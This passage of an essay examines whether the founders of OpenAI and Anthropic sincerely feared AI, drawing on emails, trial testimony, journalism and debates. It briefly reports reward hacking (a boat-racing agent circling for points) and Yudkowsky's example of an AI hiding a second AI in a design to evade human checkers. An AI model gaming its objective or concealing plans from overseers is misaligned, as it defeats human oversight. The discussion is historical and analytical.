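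In January 2018 Musk said that OpenAI was certain to fail against Google. Brockman answered with a plan to grow to 900 people by the end of 2020, and wrote that "Our biggest tool is the moral high ground." To keep it, he said, OpenAI should try to remain a non-profit and put more effort into safety, because "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." He may have been sincere, but he was also describing goodness as a competitive advantage. Musk preferred a suggestion from Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had left OpenAI for Tesla, that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla and use its profits for funding. The other founders did not agree, and Musk left the board in February.

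The table shows which motives appear in the main emails. "Ambition" covers any wish to build AGI first, control it or get rich from it.

| Email | Fear of AI | Fear of Google or DeepMind | Ambition | Recruitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, 25 May 2015 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Altman, 24 June 2015 | Yes | | Yes | Yes |
| Altman, 20 November 2015 | Yes | | | |
| Musk, 8 December 2015 | | | | Yes |
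| Sutskever, 2 January 2016 | Yes | | | Yes |
| Musk, 22 February 2016 | | Yes | | Yes |
| Sutskever, 12 July 2017 | | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sutskever and Brockman, 20 September 2017 | | Yes | Yes | |
| Brockman, 31 January 2018 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The founders wrote most often about recruitment, as one would expect of people starting any laboratory. Fear of AI appears from the first message, but after 2015 they wrote more about the risk that the wrong people would control AGI than about the risk that nobody could.

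### What the trial added

In March 2019 OpenAI set up a company whose first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit. Musk called this a "bait and switch" in a text message to Altman in 2022. He sued in 2024, and the case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026.

A law professor told Fortune (2026) that a donor who dislikes how a charity spends his money can usually do nothing except stop giving, unless the charity lied to him to get it. That exception made Brockman's private journal the most damaging evidence in the case. Another Fortune article (2026) quotes a September 2017 entry in which Brockman wrote that this was "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He also wrote that accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both their ability to choose and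 the economics.

The date of the entry affects what it proves. *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Brockman wrote it days after telling Musk that OpenAI would remain a non-profit. If so, he was planning to get rich from something he had promised not to do. But Brockman was weighing whether to accept Musk's terms, which suggests he wrote it while they were all still openly negotiating over a for-profit company. He would then have been thinking about money when everyone was, and he admitted as much to Musk and Altman in "Honest Thoughts".

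Other passages are harder to excuse. On 6 November 2017 Brockman and Altman met Musk and assured him that OpenAI would stay a non-profit. According to Local News Matters, Musk's lawyer read the jury entries in which Brockman wrote that he couldn't see them turning OpenAI into a for-profit company "without a very nasty fight", and that Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end". Brockman disclosed at the trial that his stake was worth nearly $30 billion, and Newsday (2026) reports that he had invested none of his own money.

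The journal shows that Brockman wanted to be rich and knew he was misleading a donor, but not that he thought AI was harmless. He could have wanted to make a billion dollars from AI and still been afraid of it.

The trial mostly confirmed what the emails already showed about the founders' views on who should control AGI. Vinod Khosla, one of the first investors in the for-profit company, also said that Musk had wanted to be chief executive. Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for OpenAI's board that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying" (Reuters, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026). Altman told the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Fortune, 2026). When Musk's lawyer said that people Altman had done business with called him deceptive and a liar, Altman replied, "I have heard people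 say that" (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*).

The judge ruled that existential risk was outside the scope of the trial, so the jury never considered whether the founders had sincerely feared it. The jury also did not decide whether they had betrayed their mission. On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Goldman (2026) notes in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the verdict was only advisory, but the judge agreed with it and dismissed the claims. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. Law professors Murray and Andhov (2026) point out in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* that a verdict about a deadline does not establish whether the complaint was right. They also describe open-source development as one of the two principles Musk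 says he signed up for, which is hard to reconcile with his "Yup" of January 2016.

### The superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work on keeping control of AI systems much more intelligent than people. Its leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, wrote in the announcement that superintelligence could lead to "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction", according to Mollman (2023). OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years and potentially worth more than $1 billion.

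Farrow and Marantz's investigation, published in the New Yorker in April 2026, found that the team got very little of the promised computing power. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes the article at length in *OpenAI #16*. Four people who worked on the team or closely with it put its share at between 1% and 2% of the company's computing power, and one researcher said most of that was on the oldest machines with the worst chips. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, she told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. OpenAI disputes that it was saving the better hardware for work that made money.

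The two percentages are not quite comparable. OpenAI promised a fifth of what it had in July 2023, and the four people were describing a share of everything it had when the team was at work. If OpenAI's computing power had grown tenfold in between, a team that got its full allowance at once would have had

0.20 / 10 = 2%

of the new total. But OpenAI broke up the team after only ten months, and it is unlikely to have grown nearly that fast. It had also promised to spread the allowance over four years, so a slow start would not by itself have broken the promise. Ending the team in the first year did.

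The motive for the promise is less clear. Leike told the New Yorker that the team was "a pretty effective retention tool". Altman had earlier talked about endowing a prize for alignment research, but dropped the idea in favour of a team inside the company. An OpenAI researcher who posts as roon replied to the article that the alignment team still exists and is one of the company's largest research programmes, with some of the most computing power. Mowshowitz accepts that the work is real and useful, but doubts it would help control a superintelligence.

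### Altman's removal and return

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo voted to dismiss him. Sutskever had prepared a 52-page document for the other three, and he sent his evidence as disappearing messages because he was afraid of what Altman might do. Farrow and Marantz put the total at about seventy pages, which may include the material he collected on Brockman.

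Sutskever's complaint was about Altman's character. Tech Brew's summary of the New Yorker article describes a memo that opens with a list of Altman's habits, starting with "Lying". In the memo's examples, which are mostly small, Altman offered the same job to two people, told contradictory stories about who would appear in a live broadcast, and misdescribed safety requirements. Sutskever concluded that this behaviour "does not create an environment conducive to the creation of a safe AGI". An ordinary board might only have reprimanded a chief executive for these things, but they seemed intolerable to Sutskever because he expected Altman to control the most powerful technology in history.

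Farrow and Marantz found an earlier sign of the same worry. Altman had become chief executive on the private understanding that he would resign if Brockman and Sutskever both asked him to. All three confirm this, though Brockman says the arrangement was informal and that Altman insisted on it for purely altruistic reasons. The board was alarmed when it found out.

Altman was back within five days. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, if the board did not reinstate him. Many of them certainly admired him, and the board had explained its decision poorly. But they were also weeks away from being able to sell shares at a company valuation of about $86 billion, and that sale depended on the company surviving. On the third day Sutskever signed the employees' letter and wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal.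 He, Toner and McCauley all left the board.

The founders had designed the board for this situation. In 2019 Altman told Musk that the non-profit's directors would control the new company, and in 2022 he reassured Musk that the directors could cancel everyone's shares if safety required it. When the directors used their much milder power to change the chief executive, they could not uphold the decision against opposition from shareholders.

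### The resignations of 2024

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI then closed the superalignment team. Leike wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products" and joined Anthropic later that month. Murati left in September, and in October OpenAI disbanded a second group, which had studied whether the company and the world were ready for AGI.

OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it, and told them they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance there, left in April because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly around the time of AGI. He refused to sign, though he believed this would cost him about $1.7 million, roughly 85% of his family's wealth. This is one of the clearest examples of financial sacrifice in the history of the AI labs. His refusal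 later brought him some fame, but he could hardly have counted on that at the time.

After Vox reported the policy, OpenAI dropped it, and Kokotajlo kept his shares. Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's shares and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the provision. Vox then published company documents that contained the provision and had his signature. A year later, in a court filing by twelve former employees, one of them accused Altman of lying to staff about how much he knew. By then that employee had moved to Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, so he too had an interest in the dispute.

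### What the New Yorker found

Farrow and Marantz interviewed more than a hundred people and spoke to Altman more than a dozen times. According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), they describe the evidence against him as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". They found no single decisive lie. They also spent months investigating rumours his rivals were spreading about his private life, and found nothing to support the worst of them.

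In the summer of 2017, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started a Manhattan Project for AGI and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. When they asked for evidence, he said, "I've heard things", and he never sent any. He told the New Yorker he does not remember describing China's efforts in exactly that way.

The other is a fundraising idea that staff called the "countries plan", under which OpenAI would get the great powers to bid against one another for its technology. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said Brockman wanted to create a prisoner's dilemma in which every country had to pay because refusing would be dangerous. Page Hedley, who advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, was horrified that his colleagues might sell a technology they considered extremely destructive to Vladimir Putin. The executives dropped the plan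 after several employees talked about resigning. OpenAI says it was one of many ideas it considered for a time, and Brockman says he was not serious. If Clark's account is right, Brockman was proposing to raise money by making governments afraid, which is close to what critics accuse the whole industry of doing.

Accounts also differ on how Karnofsky voted on the 2019 restructuring. He thought it undervalued the non-profit, and notes from the time record that he voted against it. The official minutes record that he abstained, and OpenAI says several employees remember him abstaining.

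Altman's tone has changed a great deal since 2015, when he wrote about extinction. In early 2023 he still said the worst case was "lights-out for all of us". But in his June 2025 post "The Gentle Singularity", he predicted that people would build ever more wonderful things for each other. He acknowledged that alignment was unsolved, but compared the problem to social media feeds that waste people's time. He told Farrow and Marantz that his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional A.I.-safety stuff". When they asked to meet OpenAI's researchers on existential safety, a spokesman replied that this was "not, like, a thing". Altman says he still prioritizes the subject and that his views have changed with circumstances.

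### Musk, Altman and Brockman

Were these men sincere throughout, sincere until ambition overtook them, or never sincere at all? The answer is probably different for each of them.

Musk was almost certainly sincere at the start. He warned about AI before he had an AI company, he paid for safety research, and his private emails are as anxious as his speeches. But he also wanted control from early on, and in 2023 he founded xAI, a competitor to OpenAI. He may still have been afraid, because someone who believes that whoever builds AGI will decide the future has more reason to want to be the one who builds it than someone who thinks it is just another product. Musk's ambition seems to have grown out of his fear, so it is hard to say that it replaced the fear.

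Brockman is harder to judge, because little of what he wrote about the danger dates from before OpenAI. By September 2017 he was thinking about a personal fortune, and by January 2018 he was describing moral standing as a tool. He also helped write "Honest Thoughts", in which he offered to give up shares and control to keep the project together, and admitted to the same greed he recorded in his journal. Both money and the mission seem to have mattered to him from fairly early on.

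Most people who call the fear a sales pitch have Altman in mind, and his critics have a good deal of evidence. Farrow writes that he very often "wants what you want in this moment". He sounded frightened in 2015, when he wanted Musk's money and the best researchers, who were frightened, but cheerful in 2025, when he wanted investment and the goodwill of an American government that disliked talk of safety. He also told Musk in 2022 that he had no equity and never had, which was not quite complete, since he acknowledged an indirect stake through Y Combinator at the trial.

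Even so, Altman was probably sincere at the start. He published his posts before he had anyone to recruit, and he sought out people who knew the argument well. Several of his proposals would have slowed his own laboratory. Mowshowitz, who harshly criticizes Altman's honesty, thinks Altman stayed candid about the risk for longer than was good for the business, but allows that he may have needed to do so to keep his staff.

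The best explanation is that Altman's ambition came to outweigh his fear, but he could also have become less afraid for honest reasons. In 2015 he wrote about machines that pursue a fixed goal with no regard for people, and the chatbots his company went on to build mostly do what people ask, which might have reassured him. That would be easier to believe if he had explained it in as much detail as he once explained the danger, and if he had kept the promises he made while he was still warning people. OpenAI failed to give the superalignment team its promised computing power while Altman was still publicly worried about extinction. In 2026 the company paused some of its training over safety concerns, which suggests that its attention to the risk is not just for show.

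### Sutskever

Sutskever was already one of the most successful researchers in AI when he joined OpenAI. Google had offered him $6 million a year to stay, while OpenAI's tax filing shows that it paid him about $1.9 million in 2016. By January 2016 he understood the argument that AI's abilities might jump suddenly. It is less clear how much this frightened him then, because he used the argument to explain when OpenAI should stop publishing, and eighteen months later he was urging Musk to buy ten times as many chips.

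By 2023 Sutskever was plainly worried. He told MIT Technology Review that it was important for any superintelligence not to "go rogue". Fortune (2025) describes excerpts from Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* in which he tells colleagues that they will build a bunker before they release AGI, and someone who knew him says that he expected AGI to bring about "a rapture". The bunker is weaker evidence of this worry than it sounds, because he wanted it to protect the scientists from governments that might fight over the technology, and it would be little use against a machine that could defeat everyone. But he was speaking privately to his own staff, and the remark suggests that he didn't think he was making ordinary software.

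He also risked more for his beliefs than any other founder. When he voted to remove Altman, he risked his job, his friendships and shares worth a fortune. The main evidence against his conviction is that he changed his mind three days later, and the money may have influenced him. But he had reason to think that the company was about to collapse and that most of its researchers would go to Microsoft, where no safety-minded board would oversee them. Signing the letter did not restore his position. He stopped coming to the office and resigned six months later.

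He still wanted to build superintelligence. In June 2024 he and two others founded a company called Safe Superintelligence, which said it would release no products until it had built a safe superintelligence, so that commercial pressure could not affect its work. Less than a year later, investors valued it at $32 billion.

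## Anthropic: Dario Amodei's record since 2013

Dario Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic a few months later with his sister Daniela and several colleagues. He had been arguing about superintelligence since at least 2013, when he was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford. In a long argument with Eliezer Yudkowsky that year, he mostly argued that Yudkowsky was too pessimistic.

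### The meeting of October 2013

Holden Karnofsky called the 27 October meeting because he, Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, then a computer science graduate student, kept complaining to one another about MIRI's strategy. Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser came to defend it. MIRI (2014) published a 62-page edited transcript.

Amodei accepted, as a matter of logic, that a highly intelligent machine could want only paperclips, and he thought most AI researchers would agree if somebody explained the argument plainly. But he doubted that engineers would build such a machine by accident. Yudkowsky asked him to imagine an AI that makes people happy by making them smile. It passes every test, becomes far more powerful, and then covers the universe with tiny smiling faces. Amodei found this design very odd, because the machine would need a detailed understanding of what makes people happy to make them smile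 at all, yet its programmers would have given it an absurdly crude goal.

Amodei suggested that safety and competence might go together, so that many dangerous AIs would fail at something else first. Yudkowsky replied that an AI has to be competent to be safe, but that competence isn't enough. A machine with a false belief makes predictions that fail, so it can notice and correct the mistake, but nothing in the world contradicts a bad goal in the same way. Language models have since given Amodei's view some support, because they can explain the difference between happiness and a smile well. But Yudkowsky had always expected the machine to know the difference and not care.

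Amodei and Yudkowsky both thought much depended on whether people could see what an AI was thinking. Amodei liked the idea of a machine that only answers questions and prints out its reasoning. Yudkowsky imagined asking such a machine to design a facility for curing malaria. The design might include a second, smaller AI labelled "malaria curing efficiency modulator", and the people checking it might miss what that meant. Amodei thought they would catch it, because they could ask the machine for its predictions, and a future with the hidden AI would eventually look different from one without it. Yudkowsky allowed that if safe AI turned out to be much easier than he expected, it would be because transparency was easier. Anthropic later made transparency one of its main fields of research.

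Amodei also had more faith in institutions. He pointed out that NASA took asteroids seriously, and he believed that DARPA, the American military's research agency, had once declined to fund synthetic biology because of safety concerns. MIRI published a summary of the disagreements, which all five men approved. It includes these:

| Question | Amodei | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Is the smiling-faces failure a realistic worry? | Implausible | Yes, as an example of a whole class |
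| Can engineers build an AI that only answers questions? | Relatively plausible | Really hard |
| Can people inspect its internal state? | Should not be too hard | Often opaque at first, and only partly clear later |
| Will people rally behind safety? | Relatively easy to arrange | Hard |
| How should MIRI present its problems to academics? | A description in plain English is enough | MIRI must solve half or more of each problem first |

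On his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander cites the transcript to show that Amodei was discussing the danger before he had a company. It does show that, but it is better evidence that he knew the argument than that he was afraid. The transcript also shows that Amodei was already an optimist by Yudkowsky's standards eight years before he founded Anthropic, which counts against his critics' claim that he talked himself into optimism to justify building AI.

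Amodei was also part of effective altruism early on. He was among the first people to sign Giving What We Can's pledge, and MIRI introduced him and its two other visitors as members of "the effective altruism community".

### "Concrete Problems" and the interviews of 2017

Amodei moved into AI soon afterwards, first at the Chinese company Baidu and then at Google. In 2016 he, Steinhardt, Chris Olah, Paul Christiano and two others wrote the paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". He more or less followed the advice he had given MIRI, describing the problems in ordinary language and trusting other researchers to formalise them.

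The paper covers five ways a learning system can go wrong. The system may damage things its goal doesn't mention, exploit a loophole in the goal, behave badly because people cannot check everything it does, try something dangerous while learning, or fail in conditions unlike those it trained on. In *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, Wiblin (2017) interviewed Amodei about the paper for 80,000 Hours, the effective altruist careers service. Amodei's example of a loophole was a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. His program found a lagoon full of targets and kept circling there, scoring well without finishing the race.

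Amodei told Wiblin he had been unhappy that people in AI safety discussed the subject too abstractly and rarely tied their worries to real systems. He thought most other researchers assumed that safety meant stopping machines from rising up against their makers. He chose problems that a cleaning robot and a superhuman machine might share, so that researchers could run experiments immediately. Someone who read only the paper could not tell how much he feared the superhuman machine.

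He was clearer in the interview, where he said he saw no reason in principle why AI could not destroy humanity, but disagreed with people at MIRI who thought it likely or almost unavoidable. He wanted to take the possibility seriously "at the very least as a tail risk", meaning an unlikely but terrible outcome. He thought there might be a more than 50% chance that safety would turn out to be manageable, and compared his work to installing a fire alarm, which is not a waste even if the smoke turns out to come from a barbecue. He also worried that a government or a disturbed individual might misuse a machine that worked as intended.

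The programmer Jeff Kaufman spoke to Amodei the same month and wrote up his notes in *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017). Amodei told him that researchers had become good at making machines predict and act, but were far behind at giving them complex goals. He said they would probably have time to catch up if AGI needed many new discoveries, but the risk was much higher if it needed only existing methods and a lot of scaling, meaning bigger models with more data and computing power. Over the next three years, Amodei helped show that scaling worked.

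### The arms race and GPT-2

Amodei joined OpenAI in the summer of 2016. A year later it had a staff of about 55, and its safety team consisted of Amodei and Christiano, with a third researcher about to start. Wiblin asked him how to stop labs from racing one another and neglecting safety. Amodei answered that he and some of DeepMind's founders had known each other for a while, and that friends can settle disagreements without fear. He and Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder, had just co-written a paper. Amodei was less sure that friendship would work once there were many labs. In 2021 he co-founded another lab, Anthropic.

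He also hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. In 2017 Hedley gave the executives a presentation on avoiding a "catastrophic" arms race, in which he suggested a coalition of AI labs that would eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. According to a New Yorker passage that Astral Codex Ten reprints, Hedley remembers that Greg Brockman kept returning to the question "How do we win?" and did not understand how the coalition would help OpenAI beat its competitors.

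Hedley recalled this years later, after organising a public campaign against OpenAI's restructuring, so he is not a neutral witness. But his account fits Brockman's emails and journal from those months, which dwell on money and competition. OpenAI kept something like the coalition in its 2018 charter, where it promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it.

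In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any piece of text in fluent English. Amodei was one of its six authors. OpenAI released a small version but held back the largest, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), because it feared people would use the model for fake news, impersonation and spam. Newspapers reported that OpenAI had built an AI too dangerous to release.

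Many researchers thought this was a publicity stunt. OpenAI had shown the model to journalists before other scientists, and the researchers pointed out that they couldn't check OpenAI's claims without the model. By August two recent graduates of Brown University had built a copy with about $50,000 of computing time. OpenAI released the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

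OpenAI's policy staff defended the decision as practice for when models really would be dangerous, and they discussed publication norms at length in 80,000 Hours' *Askell, Brundage and Clark on whether policy has a hope* (2019). Two of the three guests, Amanda Askell and Jack Clark, later went to Anthropic. Their argument is reasonable, since a lab that has never held anything back may find it hard to start when it matters. But OpenAI had no product to delay in 2019, so it lost almost nothing by waiting nine months, and the wait made it famous. The danger it named was spam and propaganda, so the episode is very little evidence of whether anyone there feared extinction. A year later OpenAI kept GPT-3 private too and charged customers to use it, and from then on it was hard to tell whether it was withholding models out of caution or for business reasons.

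### The split

The people who left OpenAI have given slightly different accounts of why. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, Amodei said that OpenAI's leaders generally shared his belief in scaling. He and his colleagues had also come to believe that "We really needed to get it right", because such models are unpredictable and people grow them more than they build them. In the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, the founders emphasised instead that most of their staff had worked together before and wanted to make a "focused research bet" on reliable AI. This was a friendly audience, since Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the institute, had led Anthropic's first round of investment.

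Alexander's version is more personal. He describes years of office politics between a safety faction under Amodei and a business faction under Brockman, in which Altman kept promising Amodei concessions and never delivered them. Alexander is openly defending the founders' sincerity, but he relies here on the New Yorker, which had obtained private notes in which Amodei complained at length about Altman.

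Amodei cannot have left OpenAI over worries about a lack of safety in scaling up ChatGPT. Alexander quotes a Fortune passage that gives this widely repeated explanation, but OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until nearly two years after Amodei left. The model that existed at the time was GPT-3, and he had led the work on it.

All of these accounts come from people with a stake in the matter. Anthropic presents itself to customers and recruits as the careful lab, and a departure on principle suits that image better than a quarrel with Brockman. The founders still gave up senior positions, and probably a good deal of equity, at the company then leading the field, but an ambitious researcher who wanted to run his own company might have made the same sacrifice.

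### Why build what you fear?

Altman told Musk in May 2015 that somebody would build AI anyway, so it would be better if that wasn't Google. Anthropic's founders made a similar argument about OpenAI. They added that a careful company among the leaders could set standards for the others, and that safety researchers need to study the most capable models.

Others would very likely have built powerful AI eventually. Google had invented the main design behind modern language models in 2017 and had large models of its own. But competition affected the timing. Google kept its chatbots inside the company until OpenAI pushed it to release them, and every new lab has given the existing ones another reason to hurry. DeepMind's sale to Google was a reason to found OpenAI, and OpenAI was a reason to found Anthropic, so each founder could truthfully say that somebody else was already building powerful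 AI.

Even if others will certainly build it, joining them helps only under some conditions. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the risk of catastrophe is 20% if a careless company leads and 10% if a careful one does. A careful company with a one-in-four chance of leading would lower the overall risk to

0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 20% = 17.5%

It would therefore do good only if it added less than 2.5 percentage points of risk by making everyone go faster. Nobody can estimate either effect that precisely.

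Some people think being first matters far more than this. In *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, Goedecke describes a common belief that the first lab to build a self-improving AI will get so far ahead that it can stop all the others. If so, anyone who thinks he can build a safe one should work day and night to win. Amodei did not hold this view in 2017, when he told Wiblin that he avoided the word "superintelligence" because nobody knew whether machines would quickly far surpass people. He seems to have moved some way towards it by 2023, when TechCrunch obtained a fundraising document in which Anthropic told investors that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for anyone to catch.

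The claim about standards has a mixed record. In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous abilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within nine months. Rivals did copy a safety measure, as the founders had predicted. However, a company can copy a framework and still leave itself a way to loosen its commitments. In 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protection.

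The research argument is the best of the three, at least in part. Amodei told Wiblin that the hardest safety problems might only become solvable in the last couple of years before AGI, in which case more years beforehand would not help much. Wiblin compared this to a student who writes an essay the night before it is due, whatever the deadline, and Amodei agreed. Researchers have indeed found kinds of deception in large models that they could not have studied in the small ones of 2017. They need access to capable models for this work, but they don't need to own or sell the most capable one. A lab a year behind the leaders could do much of the same work, and so could outsiders if companies gave them access.

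### The charge that they sped it up

Critics, some of them effective altruists, argue that Anthropic's founders did more than almost anyone to bring the danger closer. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Amodei and others at OpenAI published measurements of how language models improve with size. Their prediction error L fell with computing power C roughly as

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

so ten times the computing power cut the error by about 11%, with no sign of stopping. A company could now calculate in advance what it would get for its money. GPT-3 followed in May and confirmed the pattern at a scale nobody had tried before.

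Even their safety research helped advance AI. In the 2017 paper with DeepMind, a person watches pairs of short video clips and picks the better one in each pair, and a neural network learns from these choices what the person wants. Amodei saw this as a way to give machines goals too complicated for anyone to write down. OpenAI later used the same method to turn a language model into ChatGPT. Amodei had told Wiblin that his safety work might speed up progress, but that this was "probably a minor effect".

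Some people in AI safety think it was better that companies discovered scaling early. If they had discovered it ten years later, when chips were cheaper, they could have gone from feeble models to dangerous ones very quickly, and nobody would have had time to study the ones in between. But the boom also made chips improve faster by bringing more money to chipmakers, and it isn't obvious which effect is larger. It does seem clear that in 2017 Amodei described rapid scaling as the more dangerous route to AGI, and that he then helped persuade the industry to take it.

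### Rationalisation

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think the reasoning is mostly an excuse, though not always a dishonest one. In If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Making Sense of the Death Race*, they say the cynical explanation, in which everyone expects to die and might as well get rich first, contains some truth but is overdone. They think it more important that people at the labs have grown used to the danger. Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for human civilisation at 10–25%. Structural engineers aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance that a bridge will seriously fail in fifty years, so the bottom of his range is

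0.10 / 0.00001 = 10,000

times what they would accept, for a far worse accident.

Yudkowsky and Soares also suspect that many lab leaders only half believe what they say. They argue that a person who expected everyone he loves to die would show some grief or horror, and they see little of either. They also argue that the people now in charge are the ones who managed to convince themselves it would be all right. They talked to many of the people involved before the labs existed, and the ones who thought alignment would be really difficult did not found OpenAI.

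The comparison with bridges is unfair in one respect. An engineer who refuses to build an unsafe bridge can usually expect that nobody else will build it, but Amodei thinks somebody else will build advanced AI if he does not. Critics reply that a person who believed this would at least first seek an agreement that nobody build it. Amodei did favour coordination between labs from 2017, but he did not make Anthropic wait for it, and he published "We Must Pace the Frontier" only in September 2026.

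The record from 2013 fits selection better than half-belief. Amodei rejected Yudkowsky's most frightening scenarios when he had no company to protect and no salary from AI, so his optimism was probably sincere. But a sincere founder can still be wrong, and may have ended up in charge because he was the one who underestimated the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares also have an interest here, because they have staked their reputations on the problem being nearly impossible to solve.

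Safety-minded people are still making Amodei's choice. Goedecke notes that Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to start a non-profit, rejoined the company in 2026 because he saw a real risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

### What Anthropic did

People who feared AI funded Anthropic's start. Tallinn led its first investment round, which raised $124 million in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz took part. The next year Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX bought about $500 million of non-voting shares. This money let the founders put off looking for customers. It also makes the founders' early talk of danger weaker evidence of what they believed, because in 2021 such talk was the best way to raise money from these investors.

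Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot, Claude, in the summer of 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and chose not to release it, partly to avoid starting a race. This may be the largest sacrifice the company has made for its stated beliefs. The founders knew they were giving up the chance to be first, though they could not have known how much that would matter. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and has had far more users ever since. Anthropic launched Claude in March 2023, and by 2024 its models were among the best in the world.

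Anthropic's most important promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy was to pause training if its models became dangerous faster than it could build safeguards, and to wait until the safeguards were ready. The promise applied when competition would most tempt the company to continue, and supporters cited it as proof that Anthropic was different. Anthropic never had to pause under the policy, and a rewritten version without the promise took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Kaplan, by then the company's chief science officer, told Time that it would not have helped anyone for Anthropic to stop by itself while others raced ahead.

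He may be right, and his reasoning is the same as the founders' in 2021. But Anthropic could have reasoned the same way in 2023, when it made the promise and took credit for it. A rule that lets a company carry on whenever rivals are close will hardly ever stop anyone, because rivals are usually close. The change also weakens the claim that a careful lab improves its rivals' behaviour, since Anthropic changed its own behaviour in response to theirs.

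Two days later Amodei refused the Pentagon's demand to be allowed to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic had won a military contract worth up to $200 million in 2025, on terms that ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that fire without human control. In response to the refusal, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which could have cost it the business of every military contractor. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures.

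The refusal is strong evidence that Amodei is willing to lose money and political favour over a principle. He recovered some of the loss when sympathetic members of the public sent Claude to the top of Apple's app rankings within days, though he could not have counted on that. But neither of his conditions, on surveillance and autonomous weapons, had much to do with superintelligence. His concerns were civil liberties and defective products. He said that autonomous weapons might one day be necessary for national defence, but that current AI was not reliable enough for them. In the same week that it held to these conditions, the company gave up its main promise about catastrophe.

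### Anthropic and effective altruism

Anthropic's leaders have become reluctant to be called effective altruists. In March 2025 Daniela Amodei, the company's president, told Wired that she was no expert on effective altruism and did not identify with the terminology, which she thought was "a bit of an outdated term". She is married to Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic a couple of months earlier. Readers on the movement's forum pointed this out, along with her brother's early pledge, and several accused the company of not being fully candid.

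She had reasons to distance herself from effective altruism other than hiding a belief. Bankman-Fried had made the movement notorious, and by the autumn of 2025 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, was accusing Anthropic of frightening people to win favourable rules. Many people who came to AI safety through effective altruism have also stopped using the name. Still, her answer is hard to reconcile with the company's history. Muehlhauser sat on its board for several years while he worked for Open Philanthropy, and the trust that helps choose its directors has included the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism.

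Anthropic's ties to effective altruism have continued. Carlsmith, a philosopher who had worked at Open Philanthropy since 2019, left in late 2025 to help design Claude's character at Anthropic. In January 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that all of the company's co-founders had promised to give away 80% of their wealth. He did not call this effective altruism, although as a young scientist he had signed the Giving What We Can pledge to donate 10% of his income.

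## The 2023 extinction statement and the charge of self-interest

In May 2023, two months after Anthropic launched Claude, Dario Amodei and his two main competitors signed the extinction statement. It immediately drew suspicion, and the Los Angeles Times asked in the headline of *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) whether it was a marketing ploy.

### Who signed

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit run by the researcher Dan Hendrycks, published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023. Its signatories agreed that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

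David Krueger, an academic who is now a professor in Montreal, says in his testimony on openparliament.ca that he initiated the statement. He had worried about extinction since about 2012, when Geoffrey Hinton's online lectures persuaded him that deep learning might produce superintelligence within a few decades. He went to study under Yoshua Bengio, hoping that the experts had good reasons not to worry, but found that hardly anyone was thinking about the risk.

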